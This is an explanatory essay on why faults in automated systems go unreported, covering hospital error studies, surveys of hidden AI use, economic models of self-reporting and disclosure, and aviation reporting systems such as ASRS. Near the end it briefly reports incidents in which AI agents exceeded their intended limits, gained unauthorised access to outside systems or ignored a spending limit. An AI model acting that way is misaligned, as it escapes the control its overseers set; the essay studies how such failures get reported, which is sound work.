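Edmondson studied eight units in two teaching hospitals. Over six months, medical investigators looked for drug errors by reading patients' charts daily, visiting the units and collecting confidential reports. The units' error rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 per 1,000 patient days. Edmondson also surveyed the nurses, doctors and pharmacists about their units, and 159 of 289 replied. Units whose staff rated their nurse manager's coaching more highly had higher error rates, with a rank correlation of 0.74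 (1 would mean identical rankings). The pattern held when she allowed for how ill the patients were.

Edmondson's interpretation is that good managers' staff are more willing to reveal errors, not that these managers cause more of them, and several other results support her. The correlation with coaching was 0.79 for errors known only from voluntary reports, but 0.31 for those the investigators also found in the charts. Harmful drug reactions that involved no human error were unrelated to how staff rated the unit. A second researcher, who had seen neither the survey nor the error rates, observed all eight units and ranked them by openness about mistakes. His ranking closely matched the error rates, with one exception. In the most authoritarian unit, a nurse who had hurt a patient said the manager had made her feel "on trial".

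But with only eight units, the difference between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be chance, and Edmondson's direct measure of willingness to report correlated with error rates at only 0.55, short of the paper's threshold for significance. She acknowledged that her data couldn't separate the errors people made from the errors somebody detected.

Later researchers call the condition she described psychological safety, meaning that people believe they can speak candidly at work, including about their mistakes. Tests of its effect on recorded outcomes have given mixed results. In *Psychological safety and patient safety*, Montgomery, Chalili and colleagues (2025) found nine studies that met their criteria, and five reported a significant relationship. In one of those five, a study of 318 employees at a hospital, groups with more psychological safety reported *fewer* errors. They may have made fewer,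 or they may have discussed their errors among themselves without filing reports.

Psych Safety's *Psychological Safety and Patient Safety*, a critique of the review, points out that five of the nine studies measured reporting, which depends on candour as well as on errors. A correlation in either direction is therefore weak evidence about patient safety. The study with the most direct measures of harm, such as infections and falls, found no significant relationship.

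In these studies, psychological safety is more clearly linked to people's willingness to report errors than to whether they actually report them. Lee and Dahinten (2021), in *Psychological Safety as a Mediator*, surveyed 526 South Korean nurses and found that psychological safety helped explain why nurses with more inclusive managers had stronger intentions to report errors. The review by Montgomery and colleagues describes two analyses by Jung and colleagues in radiation oncology. In one, staff considered hypothetical incidents, and those with more psychological safety were more willing to report, especially when the incident nearly caused harm. In the other, which examined actual use of a reporting system, physicians had the most psychological safety, but professions with less of it were more likely to file reports. Physicians may feel free to speak up but see filing reports as someone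 else's job.

### Hidden use, useful tools and attachment

An employee who hides that she uses an AI tool can hardly report its faults. The University of Melbourne and KPMG asked employees how often they had done certain things at work, including "Avoided revealing when you've used AI tools in your work" and "Presented AI-generated content as your own". Of the employees who use AI, 57% admitted to this kind of non-transparent use.

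The 57% must include people who answered "rarely" on a scale from "never" to "very often", because no single item had that many people answering "sometimes" or more. An employee who once sent an email drafted by a chatbot without saying so would count, though few overseers need to know about that. The survey also didn't ask whether anyone had hidden a *fault*. However, the researchers suspect the true figures are higher, since people understate their bad behaviour even in anonymous surveys.

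Bans don't seem to help much. Among employees whose organisation had banned generative AI, 67% reported using AI in ways that broke its rules, compared with 56% where a policy guided its use and 33% where there was no policy. Part of this gap exists almost by definition, because an employee without a policy has fewer rules to break. But the figures also include uploading company information to public tools, which people can do with or without a policy.

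A ban also gives people a reason to hide the tool's faults. If an employee reports that a forbidden chatbot made a mistake, she reveals that she was using it and will probably have to stop. In the survey, 48% of employees worried about being left behind if they did not use AI. Some of them probably keep quiet about faults for this reason, but the survey didn't test this.

Bomb-disposal crews have far more to lose. One team leader told Carpenter that without a robot he would have to put on the bomb suit and approach the device himself. If a report led the army to withdraw a whole model for repairs, crews like his might have to take that risk for months. Even so, he and his colleagues complained to Carpenter about lost radio connections, dead batteries and tangled cables. They didn't seem reluctant to criticise a machine that kept them alive, at least to an outsider who couldn't take it away.

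Press stories have described soldiers bonding with their robots, and a maintainer who is fond of a machine might overlook or excuse its failings. Carpenter found some signs of attachment. Crews called robots "he" or "she" or treated them as mascots, and according to the University of Washington's *Emotional attachment to robots could affect outcome on battlefield*, they felt frustration, anger and even sadness when a robot was destroyed. But they mostly described the robots as tools and said attachment did not affect their work. The closest anyone came to defending a robot was when the same team leader, checking his transcript, asked Carpenter to change a remark that you "always" have problems with robots to say that you "can" have them. He may just have wanted to be accurate.

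### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks these conditions by how strong the evidence is that they affect reporting, strongest first. Observed behaviour counts for more than what people say about themselves.

| Condition | Observed behaviour | Self-report |
|---|---|---|
| Relying on automation, so that faults go unnoticed | A controlled experiment found a large effect | Not needed |
| Thinking that a corrected fault isn't worth reporting | Tucker's nurses rarely passed failures on; the chemical plant's reports rarely mentioned people's own errors | The operators' diaries gave this kind of reason |
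| Having a manager who is open about mistakes | Edmondson's eight units support it; later studies conflict | Lee and Dahinten's nurses said they would report more |
| Expecting to take the blame | Case histories show the blame, but not its effect on reporting | Staff at the chemical plant suspected it; the diaries never mentioned it |
| Hiding the use of AI | None | Common in the survey by University of Melbourne and KPMG, which didn't ask about faults |
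| Fear of losing a useful tool, or attachment to it | None | Carpenter's interviewees criticised their robots freely |

The second and third rows are close. I put the corrected faults higher because the evidence from two quite different industries points the same way, whereas the studies of managers found effects in opposite directions.

A condition can rank low and still matter. Hidden use of AI tools could be one of the most common reasons employers don't hear about the tools' faults, but so far the evidence is what employees say in surveys. An employer could learn more by comparing an anonymous staff survey with its network logs, then checking how many of the tools in use had ever appeared in a fault report.

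## How penalties, immunity and rewards change the choice to report

A maintainer who has recognised a fault may weigh the trouble of reporting it against the risk of keeping quiet. Economists who study law enforcement treat this as a comparison of expected costs, which lets an overseer estimate the effect of a penalty, immunity or reward before introducing it. The comparison applies to people who know of a fault and have a reason to hide it. It explains little about the operators at the Dutch chemical plant, who mostly thought their corrected errors weren't worth reporting.

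### The reporter's formula

Let R be the penalty a maintainer still faces after reporting, C the personal cost of reporting, such as retaliation or embarrassment, and B what the maintainer gains if somebody repairs the fault. Let q be the chance that the overseer discovers the concealment, and S the penalty for it. A maintainer who looks only at expected costs reports when

R + C − B < qS

Suppose a technician at the invented delivery-robot company has been switching off a collision sensor to save time. The chance of discovery is 10% and the penalty for concealment is $100,000, so the expected cost of silence is $10,000. The company offers full immunity, which makes R zero. But the technician's manager will retaliate with bad shifts and a missed promotion, which would cost the technician $15,000, and a proper repair would save the technician $2,000 of work. Reporting therefore has a net cost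 of $13,000, which is more than the cost of silence, so the technician stays silent despite the immunity. If the company raises the chance of discovery to 20%, the expected cost of silence rises to $20,000 and the technician reports.

Immunity can only remove the official penalty, so it cannot make up for retaliation. If the chance of discovery stays at 10%, the company could change the technician's mind by keeping the cost of retaliation below $12,000 or by paying a reward of more than $3,000 (a negative R). A penalty above $130,000 would also work in theory, but the increase would add little deterrence for someone who already can't pay $100,000.

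A worse problem with the reward is that it could encourage people to create faults. The company can't easily tell how much retaliation each person expects, so it would have to offer everyone the same sum. A technician who expects little retaliation from a friendly manager could then make money by disabling sensors and reporting the faults.

In practice, technicians act on their own estimate of q, so a company that doubles its inspections without telling anyone has not changed the choice. Retaliation may begin the same week as the report, while discovery of an unreported fault may be years away, and many people give distant penalties less weight than the formula does. Some people will report even at a loss because they think it is right.

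A company deciding whether to tell a regulator about a fault makes the same comparison, but its costs of reporting are lawsuits and lost customers. Whether the regulator would find out anyway depends partly on the company's own staff, so protecting employees who go to the regulator, or paying them whistleblower awards, also gives the company a reason to report first.

### Reduced penalties and deterrence

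*Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows that reducing the penalty for people who confess need not lead people to break more rules. In its model, an authority examines people at random, and each examination costs money. Anyone who confesses beforehand pays a smaller penalty and is not examined. The authority sets the smaller penalty equal to the chance of examination times the full penalty. In the notation above, this is R = qS if reporting brings no other personal harm or benefit.

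With a 10% chance of discovery and a full penalty of $100,000, the reduced penalty for confessing is $10,000. Without the offer, a technician who disables a sensor loses $10,000 on average. With it, the technician can confess and lose $10,000 for certain, or stay silent and still lose $10,000 on average. So with or without the offer, someone who values the time saved at $8,000 would leave the sensor on, and someone who values it at $12,000 would switch it off. The offer changes nobody's decision about the sensor, and setting the reduced penalty slightly below $10,000 would make confessing the better choice.

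Suppose the company has 1,000 technicians, 100 of whom disable their sensors. Without confessions, it audits 100 people and catches about 10 offenders. If all 100 offenders confess, it audits 90 of the other 900 and knows about all 100 disabled sensors. Confessions save only 10 audits because most technicians follow the rules. To an overseer who wants to repair machines, learning about the other 90 disabled sensors matters much more. Kaplow and Shavell mention this benefit only in a footnote, noting that an early report of a toxic spill may help limit the damage.

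Under full immunity, however, a technician can disable the sensor, confess and lose nothing, so the penalty no longer deters anyone who plans to confess. This matters less for honest mistakes, because people don't choose to make them. Aviation's immunity rules accordingly exclude deliberate violations.

The discount for confessing should shrink as evidence accumulates. If the full penalty is $100,000 and an investigation has raised the chance of discovery to 60%, the matching penalty for confessing is $60,000. Kaplow and Shavell make this point about police work, arguing that suspects should get a large reduction if they confess before the police have much evidence. An overseer who gives late confessors the full discount encourages people to wait and see whether the investigation makes progress.

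People may still not confess for several reasons. Authorities often reduce the penalty only modestly for those who confess, even when punishment is far from certain. People may underestimate the penalty or the risk, or may not know that they have broken a rule. And some know that their own violation is unusually hard to detect. If the full penalty is $100,000 and a technician who works alone at night has a 2% chance of being caught, the expected penalty for staying silent is $2,000, which is less than a reduced penalty of $10,000 for confessing. The discount therefore works worst for the faults that an overseer is least likely to find by other means.

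If audits under this scheme sometimes make mistakes and every offender confesses, then everyone whom an audit later convicts of hiding a violation is innocent. The overseer has to keep punishing these people, because offenders would otherwise have no reason to confess. A company that believed the model would be unlikely to do this for long.

### What an overseer can infer from silence

An overseer might not need penalties if it assumes the worst about anyone who stays silent. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately developed this argument in 1981, in work on sellers who know more than buyers about their goods.

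Suppose five robot makers have fault rates of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 per 1,000 hours. Each knows its own rate and can prove it at no cost. If all five are silent, customers expect the average, 3. The makers with rates of 1 and 2 publish because their rates are better than that. The average among the silent makers is now 4, so the maker with a rate of 3 has a reason to publish. That raises the average to 4.5, and the maker with a rate of 4 publishes too. Only the worst maker is left, and customers can infer from its silence that its rate is 5. Economists call this process unravelling.

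It depends on customers knowing that every maker has measured its fault rate. Ronald Dye's reply, published in 1985, was that a silent company may simply have nothing to disclose. Add five makers that have never measured their rates, which average 3. The makers with rates of 1, 2 and 3 still publish. The seven silent makers are the five that never measured and the two with rates of 4 and 5, and their average is

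(5 × 3 + 4 + 5) / 7 = 3.4

A maker with a rate of 4 would look worse if it published its rate, so unravelling stops. The two bad makers look better than they are, while the five that don't know their rates look slightly worse.

*Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) uses the same reasoning in a model of firms that choose whether to investigate their products. An ignorant firm would like to prove that it is ignorant and escape suspicion, but Polinsky and Shavell assume that no private auditor could certify that a firm doesn't know something. A government has a better chance of finding out, since it can demand documents and compel testimony under oath. AECL, for example, in effect claimed not to have known about the first Therac-25 overdose, and the FDA could infer little from the company's silence without knowing when the company had learned of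 the accident.

Punishing companies that hide bad news can change what silence means. *No news is good news* (Marinovic and Varas, 2016) models a firm that investors may sue for failing to disclose bad news, and finds that this risk crowds out disclosures of good news. If a company with bad news would probably have disclosed it, silence is reassuring, so a company with good news has less need to publish it. An overseer who takes silence as a good sign is relying heavily on the penalty having made companies disclose bad news.

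### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Laws that make companies disclose what they know are meant to stop them from hiding bad results, but they can also discourage testing. *Quality Testing and Disclosure* (Matthews and Postlewaite, 1985) shows that mandatory disclosure is the only condition under which a seller will decline to test and disclose.

When disclosure is voluntary and testing is cheap, customers assume that a seller that publishes no results has tested its product and disliked what it found. The seller would face this suspicion even if it hadn't tested, so it may as well test. When the law requires sellers to publish every result, customers can infer that a law-abiding seller that publishes nothing hasn't tested. They then expect its product to be of average quality, and the seller may choose not to test rather than risk having to publish a bad result.

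Polinsky and Shavell add the cost of the test, which differs between firms. For example, suppose six robot makers are each equally likely to have a fault rate of 1 or 5. A maker earns $100,000 if customers expect a rate of 1, $60,000 if they expect 3, $40,000 if they expect 4 and $20,000 if they expect 5.

| | Duty to disclose | Voluntary disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Rate customers expect from a silent maker | 3 | 4 |
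| Profit without testing | $60,000 | $40,000 |
| Profit after a good test | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Profit after a bad test | $20,000 | $40,000, by staying silent |
| Average profit with testing | $60,000 | $70,000 |
| Most a maker would pay for the test | $0 | $30,000 |

The 4 in the last column is correct if four makers can test for less than $30,000 and the other two can't. On average, two of the four get good results and publish them. The two with bad results stay silent and can't be told apart from the two that didn't test. The average rate among these silent makers is 4. Under a duty to disclose, no maker tests, so nobody learns anything. The example overstates the effect, because in Polinsky and Shavell's model a firm can adjust its price to the result. A test is therefore worth something even under the duty, though always less than under voluntary disclosure.

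In the model, either rule can be better for society. A duty to disclose gives customers everything the firms know, while voluntary disclosure leads firms to learn more and to publish more good news. The model doesn't settle which rule is better for overseeing machines, because it leaves out what a company might do after a bad test. A maker that secretly learns its robots are dangerous might repair them, which favours voluntary disclosure. If it doesn't repair them, hospitals will go on using the robots without taking precautions.

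Neither paper measures how companies behave, so the size of the effect is uncertain. But any rule that covers only faults a company knows about could plausibly encourage it to avoid learning about them. A company that kept sparse logs or discouraged engineers from writing down their suspicions would have less to report and repair.

Liability for harm can encourage disclosure. Polinsky and Shavell find that if a firm must pay for all the harm its product causes, whether or not it was careless, customers have less reason to worry about the risk and the disclosure rule stops affecting their purchases. The firm still wants to know the risk to set its price. If customers can also reduce the harm by being careful, the firm gains from warning them even when the news is bad. This works only if injured people can show what hurt them and the firm can afford to pay. The Therac-25's victims could not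 at first show what had caused their injuries.

The more direct solution is to require testing as well as disclosure, but the regulator then has to know which tests matter. Polinsky and Shavell give two American examples. Bicycle makers must test their brakes with a 150-pound rider, but not with a heavier one. Mattress makers must test resistance to a flame for 30 minutes, but not whether the smoke is toxic.

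### Acting without a report

Retaliation kept the technician silent in the first example, and an overseer can increase the risk of it by responding to reports. Suppose a supervisor tells technicians to leave the sensors off, and the safety office inspects only when somebody complains. The supervisor then knows from any inspection that somebody complained. On a small team the supervisor can guess who, so keeping the reporter's name secret doesn't help much.

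*Crime, Intimidation, and Whistleblowing* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2018) models whistleblowing as a game between an overseer, a person who may misbehave, and a potential whistleblower. The person who misbehaves can threaten to retaliate against the whistleblower if the overseer intervenes. If the overseer intervenes only after a complaint, this threat is easy to make, because it never has to be carried out when the whistleblower stays silent. An overseer who responds too readily to complaints therefore stops receiving them. The remedy is to make intervention depend less on complaints, which includes sometimes intervening when nobody has complained.

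In the technician's case, suppose the safety office still inspects after every report but also inspects 30% of teams that have sent none. The supervisor retaliates after any inspection. A silent technician now has a 30% chance of suffering the $15,000 retaliation and gaining the $2,000 repair anyway. Reporting raises that chance to 100%, so the extra cost of reporting is

(1 − 0.3) × ($15,000 − $2,000) = $9,100

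This is less than the $10,000 expected cost of silence, so the technician reports even if the chance of discovery stays the same. The surprise inspections would probably raise that chance. If the supervisor also stops retaliating because an inspection is no longer evidence that someone reported, the expected cost of reporting falls further.

The office could also weaken the link between reports and inspections by ignoring some reports, but that would be reckless when a robot might hurt a patient. Extra inspections are safer, though they cost money and disrupt teams that have done nothing wrong. Both kinds of inspection must also look the same, because an inspector who walks straight to the disabled sensor reveals to the supervisor that someone reported it.

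In a field experiment described in *Monitoring Harassment in Organizations*, Boudreau, Chassang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 2,245 workers by phone at two plants of a Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer and asked whether their supervisors had harassed them. For a randomly chosen group, the survey automatically recorded some answers as complaints, whatever the worker had said. If the answers leaked, a worker in that group could plausibly say the computer had entered the complaint.

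Under ordinary questioning, 1.5% of workers reported physical harassment, 1.8% reported sexual harassment and 9.9% reported threats. The automatic complaints raised these rates by 290%, 271% and 45%, respectively. Neither friendly conversation before the questions nor leaving out the name of the worker's team had a significant effect.

The overseer can still estimate the total because it knows how many complaints the computer added. If it had recorded 20% of answers as complaints automatically (an invented figure) and 24.6% of all records were complaints, then the share of workers who meant to complain would be

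(0.246 − 0.2) / (1 − 0.2) = 5.75%

This is close to the 5.7% that Boudreau and colleagues estimate for physical harassment. In an older version of the method, respondents roll a die in private and answer "yes" on certain numbers, whatever the truth. Frightened respondents tend to ignore the die and say "no", so a "yes" becomes incriminating again. They can't do this when the computer does the randomizing.

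The experiment is good evidence that fear of exposure suppresses reports. It is weaker evidence for the inspection policy, because it varied how the survey recorded answers, not how managers responded to them. The researchers also could not check whether each complaint was true, and the protection the computer gives workers also makes it safer for them to accuse someone falsely.

Overseers often guard against false accusations by waiting for a second complaint. In the clothing plants this would have missed most cases, because only 14% of the surveyed teams with at least one worker who reported physical harassment had a second. Heavy penalties may make corroboration even less reliable. Pei and Strulovici (2019), in *Strategic Abuse and Accuser Credibility*, model a person in power who may abuse several subordinates, each of whom is more willing to report if others do. A large punishment gives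 the abuser reason to avoid having several victims at once, so a victim has less reason to expect that a colleague was also abused and will report. In their model, reports can become almost uninformative and abuse common, and one remedy is a smaller punishment. The result may not apply to machine faults, because an overseer can often confirm them by examining the machine.

### Instruments for encouraging disclosure

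| Instrument | What it assumes | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Heavier penalty for concealment | People expect discovery and can pay | Discovery seems remote, or the penalty exceeds what they own |
| More inspections | Inspectors can recognise the fault, and people know they are looking | The fault leaves no trace, or nobody hears of the change |
| Full immunity | The official penalty is what keeps people silent | Managers retaliate; deliberate violators confess for free |
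| Reduced penalty for confessing | The discount matches each person's chance of discovery | People with well-hidden faults stay silent |
| Reward for reporting | The overseer can tell real faults from staged ones | People create faults in order to report them |
| Assuming the worst about silence | The overseer knows that the silent party has the information | Bad companies hide among ignorant ones |
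| Duty to disclose known faults | The overseer can establish what a company knew | Companies avoid testing |
| Duty to test | The regulator knows which tests matter | Companies pass narrow tests and miss other dangers |
| Inspections without a report | They look the same as inspections after one | The inspector's behaviour exposes the reporter |

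## How to run a protected reporting system

The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) is a US programme that lets pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and other aviation workers report safety problems, including their own mistakes, without the regulator learning who they are. It began after a crash much like one that another airline had narrowly avoided six weeks earlier. It has run since 1976, and other industries and countries have copied it.

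### TWA Flight 514

On 1 December 1974, a Trans World Airlines Boeing 727 was approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, in poor visibility. A controller cleared it for the approach when it was 44 miles away, without giving a minimum altitude. The crew took this to mean they could descend to 1,800 feet. According to *Trans World Airlines Flight 514, N54328*, an account by the US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the captain noticed during the descent that the chart gave a minimum of 3,400 feet for that stretch. The crew decided the clearance overrode it. The plane hit a mountain about 25 miles from the airport, killing all 92 people on board.

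That October, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same clearance in the same place and just missed the mountain. United told its own pilots, but as NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) explains, no system existed for passing the details to pilots at other airlines.

The FAA had also received warnings. The US Air Force had questioned the FAA's approach procedures since 1967. In July 1970, TWA wrote to the FAA that pilots and controllers needed to agree on what a pilot could do after a clearance that gave no altitude, and called the situation potentially disastrous. According to the accident report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US air crashes, the FAA replied that it was studying the problem, then sent controllers a notice about the misunderstanding in December 1970 and cancelled it the following June. The NTSB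 concluded that the FAA had not been responsive to the long-standing concerns of the people who used the air traffic system.

The reporting system that followed helped keep warnings from staying inside one company, as United's had. It did much less to ensure that the FAA acted on the warnings it received, though an earlier one had changed little.

### From report to alert

The FAA created its reporting programme in April 1975 and then arranged for NASA, which does aviation research but cannot punish pilots, to receive the reports. The FAA had recognised that its own "regulatory and enforcement roles" would discourage people from trusting the programme, according to a statement quoted in the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association's *NASA seeks input on aviation safety program*. The FAA pays for the system and grants the immunity.

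The FAA's circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) promises that the FAA will not ask NASA for reports or for anything else that might identify the people in them, and will not use the reports in enforcement. The exceptions are reports of crimes, which NASA passes to the Department of Justice and the FAA, and reports of accidents, which it passes to the NTSB and the FAA, in both cases with the names attached. NASA therefore tells people not to send it such reports.

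Each form has a strip with the reporter's name and contact details. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read every report within five working days, and an analyst may phone the reporter if something is unclear. NASA then removes all identifying details, stamps the strip with the date, returns it to the reporter without keeping a copy, and destroys the original report. The FAA's older *Advisory Circular 00-46D* said NASA would normally remove identities within 72 hours, while the current one says only that it will do so "within a timely manner". The FAA says nobody has breached the system's confidentiality under NASA's management.

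After that, the returned strip is the reporter's only proof of having filed. It becomes useful if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, perhaps from a controller. The FAA can still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if four conditions hold:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person lacks qualification or competence.
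- The FAA has not found the person to have committed a violation in the previous five years.
- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they became aware of it or should have.

The last condition used to be stricter. AOPA's *Time to file a NASA report* explains that the ten days always ran from the flight until the FAA issued a new version of the circular in 2011.

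The FAA cannot use a report to penalize the person who filed it, and if it discovers the violation by itself, it waives the penalty that a colleague who stayed silent would face. This is more generous than economists' models, in which people who confess still receive a reduced penalty. But the FAA can record a violation even when it waives the penalty, so a pilot who has relied on the waiver once can't count on it again for five years. The waiver also binds only the FAA, so an employer could still discipline the reporter. Someone who broke a rule on purpose gets no waiver, although NASA still conceals their name unless they describe a crime or an accident.

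When a report reveals a hazard, NASA sends an alert to whoever can fix it, but it can't order anyone to act. After one alert in 2023, the FAA found that a published chart and the controllers' chart showed different directions for the same holding pattern, and it committed to correcting them. Another alert led Los Angeles airport to plan a larger painted "X" on some confusing pavement.

In June 2026 NASA received 11,992 reports and issued 35 alerts, or about one for every 340 reports, according to NASA's *General Aviation in Complex Airspace* (2026). Since 1976 it has received more than 2.3 million reports and issued over 8,150 alerts. Reports that don't lead to alerts can still be useful, because NASA adds selected ones to a public database and uses them in research and a monthly newsletter.

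Airline and air-taxi pilots sent 48% of the June reports, and mechanics sent 2%. Some mechanics probably report elsewhere, because the FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different jobs, as Wei and Heim point out. Mechanics may also have less need for the protection that reporting gives, because a badly fitted part may stay hidden for years, while a controller can see on radar that a pilot is at the wrong altitude.

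### Denmark and the European Union

The effect of ASRS on reporting is hard to measure because there was no comparable count before it began. Denmark's 2001 reporting law provides a better test. Before it passed, Danish air traffic controllers who reported a mistake risked punishment, and journalists could obtain the reports under freedom of information law. The new law made failure to report an offence, but it protected controllers from prosecution and discipline if they reported within 72 hours, except in cases of accident, sabotage or intoxication. It also kept the reports confidential and penalised anyone who leaked them.

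Controllers filed 15 reports in the year before the change and 980 in the first year after it, according to *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), a guide by the Global Aviation Information Network, an international safety group. If the number of reportable events stayed the same and the 980 reports covered all of them, controllers had reported about 1.5% of events in the year before the change. The real figure could be higher, because the new duty probably led controllers to report minor events they would once have ignored.

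The comparison can't separate the effects of immunity, confidentiality and the duty to report, because all three were introduced together. Immunity and confidentiality probably accounted for much of the difference, since it is hard to enforce a duty to report something only the controller knows about. But there was no comparison group, and other changes that year could have contributed.

EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, also combines a duty to report with protection for those who do. Pilots, controllers, maintenance engineers and certain other staff must report listed kinds of serious event within 72 hours, normally to their employer. The employer then has 72 hours to tell the national authority. Staff can report anything else voluntarily. If the employer finds a safety risk, it must send the authority its preliminary analysis within 30 days and should normally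 finish the analysis within three months.

Employers may not penalise staff for what they report. Governments may not bring proceedings over unintended violations that they know about only from a report, although national criminal law can override this. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or serious disregard of an obvious risk. Each country must also name a body that staff can complain to if their employer breaks these rules.

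The regulation covers disclosure to the employer and then to the regulator. However, a European controller has to trust her employer's safety department with her name, while an American controller can report directly to NASA.

### Design choices

A reporting system can be confidential at first and anonymous later. ASRS works this way, so its analysts can ask the reporter questions before they return the strip that identifies her. After that, NASA can't call her again if five similar reports arrive over the next year, or tell her what came of her own. A designer could give each reporter a random reference number and publish replies under it, so that she could follow the case without anyone keeping her name.

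A company can act faster on reports made through an internal channel, because it owns the equipment and can repair it. An outside body can compare companies, which nobody did for United and TWA. A reporting system can include both, as when the FAA lets organisations forward copies of their internal reports to NASA. Combining learning with punishment in one system is harder. Wei and Heim found that systems with both aims are rare, because the prospect of a fine deters people from reporting.

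Any system that promises immunity needs a rule for which errors it covers. Under the principle of just culture, people should not suffer for honest mistakes they report but should still answer for recklessness and deliberate violations. The American waiver depends mainly on intent, so a very careless pilot can still qualify if the carelessness was inadvertent and no accident followed. The EU's rule excludes gross negligence.

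Neither rule deals easily with a technician who switches off a collision sensor to save time. She did it on purpose, so the American waiver would not cover her. But if all her colleagues do the same because the sensor keeps stopping the robot for no reason, the overseer badly needs to know. Many organisations ask whether a colleague with the same training might have done the same thing in the same situation, and if so, they don't blame the individual. This test excuses the technician, but it would also excuse a whole team that had become reckless.

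The safety researcher Sidney Dekker argues in *Just Culture* (2007) that there is no clear line between honest and culpable acts, so it matters most who draws it. People judging after an accident know how it ended, which makes the risk look more obvious than it was. A manager may also have an interest in blaming the operator instead of the equipment. An organisation can partly address these problems by choosing the judges before anything goes wrong and including people who do the same job as the person being judged. This arrangement does not bind a public prosecutor, so people who know that may still not report faults.

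Reporters also need to see that reporting does some good. NASA's newsletter, which gets about 1.5 million reads a year, prints extracts from reports, so a reporter may see her own story in it. But publishing a report doesn't fix the problem. The August 2026 issue included a report from a controller who had watched a small plane cross the path of a jet approaching Teterboro airport, near New York. The controller begged somebody to review the approach and added, "Controllers have been screaming about this for years." NASA doesn't verify reports, so the controller may have overstated the danger. Even so, a controller who has warned about the same approach for years has little reason to write again.

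### Objections

Critics argue that immunity shelters negligence, and the FAA once partly agreed. The immunity was broader in the 1970s, and the agency came to believe that it prevented proper enforcement. Its administrator, Langhorne Bond, proposed to narrow what he called "blanket immunity", but he modified the plan after the aviation community immediately objected. Under the present waiver, the FAA gives up only the penalties in cases it discovers by itself, and it can still record the violation. In return, it hears about problems it would otherwise have missed. That seems a good exchange for small, unintended errors. It is less clearly good for gross carelessness, which a penalty might deter, and the European exclusion of such cases seems better.

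A second objection is that voluntary reports cannot show how often something happens. NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic. That 39% fall does not show whether each flight became safer. But many reports are useful without a rate. For example, a single report can reveal that two charts disagree, so that somebody can correct them. An overseer that needs a rate can sometimes estimate separately what share of incidents gets reported. Wei and Heim cite a study that estimated that 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems.

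More reports also need not mean more safety, and organisations can interpret either a rise or a fall as good news. When NASA's intake rose in 2023, the agency called the increase a "positive indication of a healthy safety culture", according to AVweb's *NASA Says ASRS Record Numbers Reflect ‘Healthy Safety Culture’*. When reports to a programme for charter airlines fell in 2025, the Air Charter Safety Foundation described the fall as an encouraging sign that safety measures were working, in its *2025 ASAP Annual Safety Overview*. Either interpretation could be right. However, the foundation also planned to watch for "Reporting Fatigue", and AIN (2025), an aviation news outlet, had reported earlier that year that staff might be taking part less. AIN thought this the more likely explanation because NASA was still receiving about 11,000 reports a month.

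That was up from 8,841 a month in 2023. But Ryan reports in *Severe Runway Incursions Jump 44% in 2025* that severe runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is wrongly on a runway, rose 44% in 2025. Incursions might have risen even more without ASRS, so one year's figures don't show that it is failing. A better test would be how many alerts led to a repair and how long each repair took. NASA concedes that the number of accidents prevented is unknowable.

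### Applying the model to AI developers

Something like United's near miss may already have happened in AI. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) mentions recent incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic in which AI agents exceeded their intended limits and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. A laboratory that learns of such a failure at a competitor can check its own test environments for the same weakness. Reports made through an internal channel, such as OpenAI's process for flagging incidents, reach other laboratories only if somebody passes them on.

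Removing names would protect AI developers much less than it protects pilots. Only a few companies train the most capable models, so a competitor might recognise the company from the date and the kind of test. The technical details are even more revealing. Pustozerova and colleagues, drawing on 23 experts, recommend recording an agent's memory, its level of autonomy and the tools it used. An outside analyst may need these details to understand the incident, but the details could also reveal trade secrets.

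A collection of these reports would also be valuable to attackers, and Pustozerova and colleagues warn about leaks and attacks on the reporting system. Destroying the originals, as NASA does, would limit what attackers could steal, but investigators might then be unable to reproduce an earlier incident when a similar one occurs. One compromise is for the developer to keep the full records while the outside body holds only a short account of what went wrong. The outside body would then have to trust the developer not to alter the records.

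The body would also need analysts who understand these systems. NASA employs active and retired pilots, along with retired controllers and mechanics, as analysts, but many people with equivalent AI experience work for a developer or have just left one. A company may not want to describe its mistakes to a competitor's former engineer.

The FAA's waiver would do little for most AI engineers. A pilot who reports flying too low is usually reporting her own error and could lose her licence. An engineer who reports that an agent exceeded its permissions has no licence to lose and may have broken no rule. She is more at risk from her employer, which can dismiss her or accuse her of breaching a confidentiality agreement, so she needs something closer to the European ban on retaliation.

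The company, however, may want immunity for itself, which makes the objection about negligence more serious. A pilot misreads a chart by accident, but a company that skips a safeguard to launch sooner has usually done so deliberately. Immunity limited to inadvertent faults would not cover that decision, so the company would have less reason to report its consequences.

These problems are smaller for the businesses that use AI agents than for the companies that develop them. There are far more of these businesses, and many run the same models and tools, so removing a business's name from a report makes it harder to tell who sent it. A hospital or bank could report that an agent had ignored a spending limit without revealing how its developer trained the model. Existing public databases of AI incidents could collect such reports, but Wei and Heim find that these databases lack support from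 industry and government and often lack the detail needed to learn from an incident. A protected channel for these businesses could start with faults in widely used tools, where one report might warn thousands of other users.

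## When a company withholds a fault from outsiders

When staff report a fault to their own company, outsiders still don't know about it until the company discloses it. The three cases below involve Cruise, which ran driverless taxis; the British Post Office and its software supplier, Fujitsu; and Boeing. In each case, insiders knew something important about an automated system that outsiders needed to know but didn't. It helps to ask who knew, what the overseer was told, what the company left out, how that information emerged and what the consequences were.

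### Cruise, October 2023

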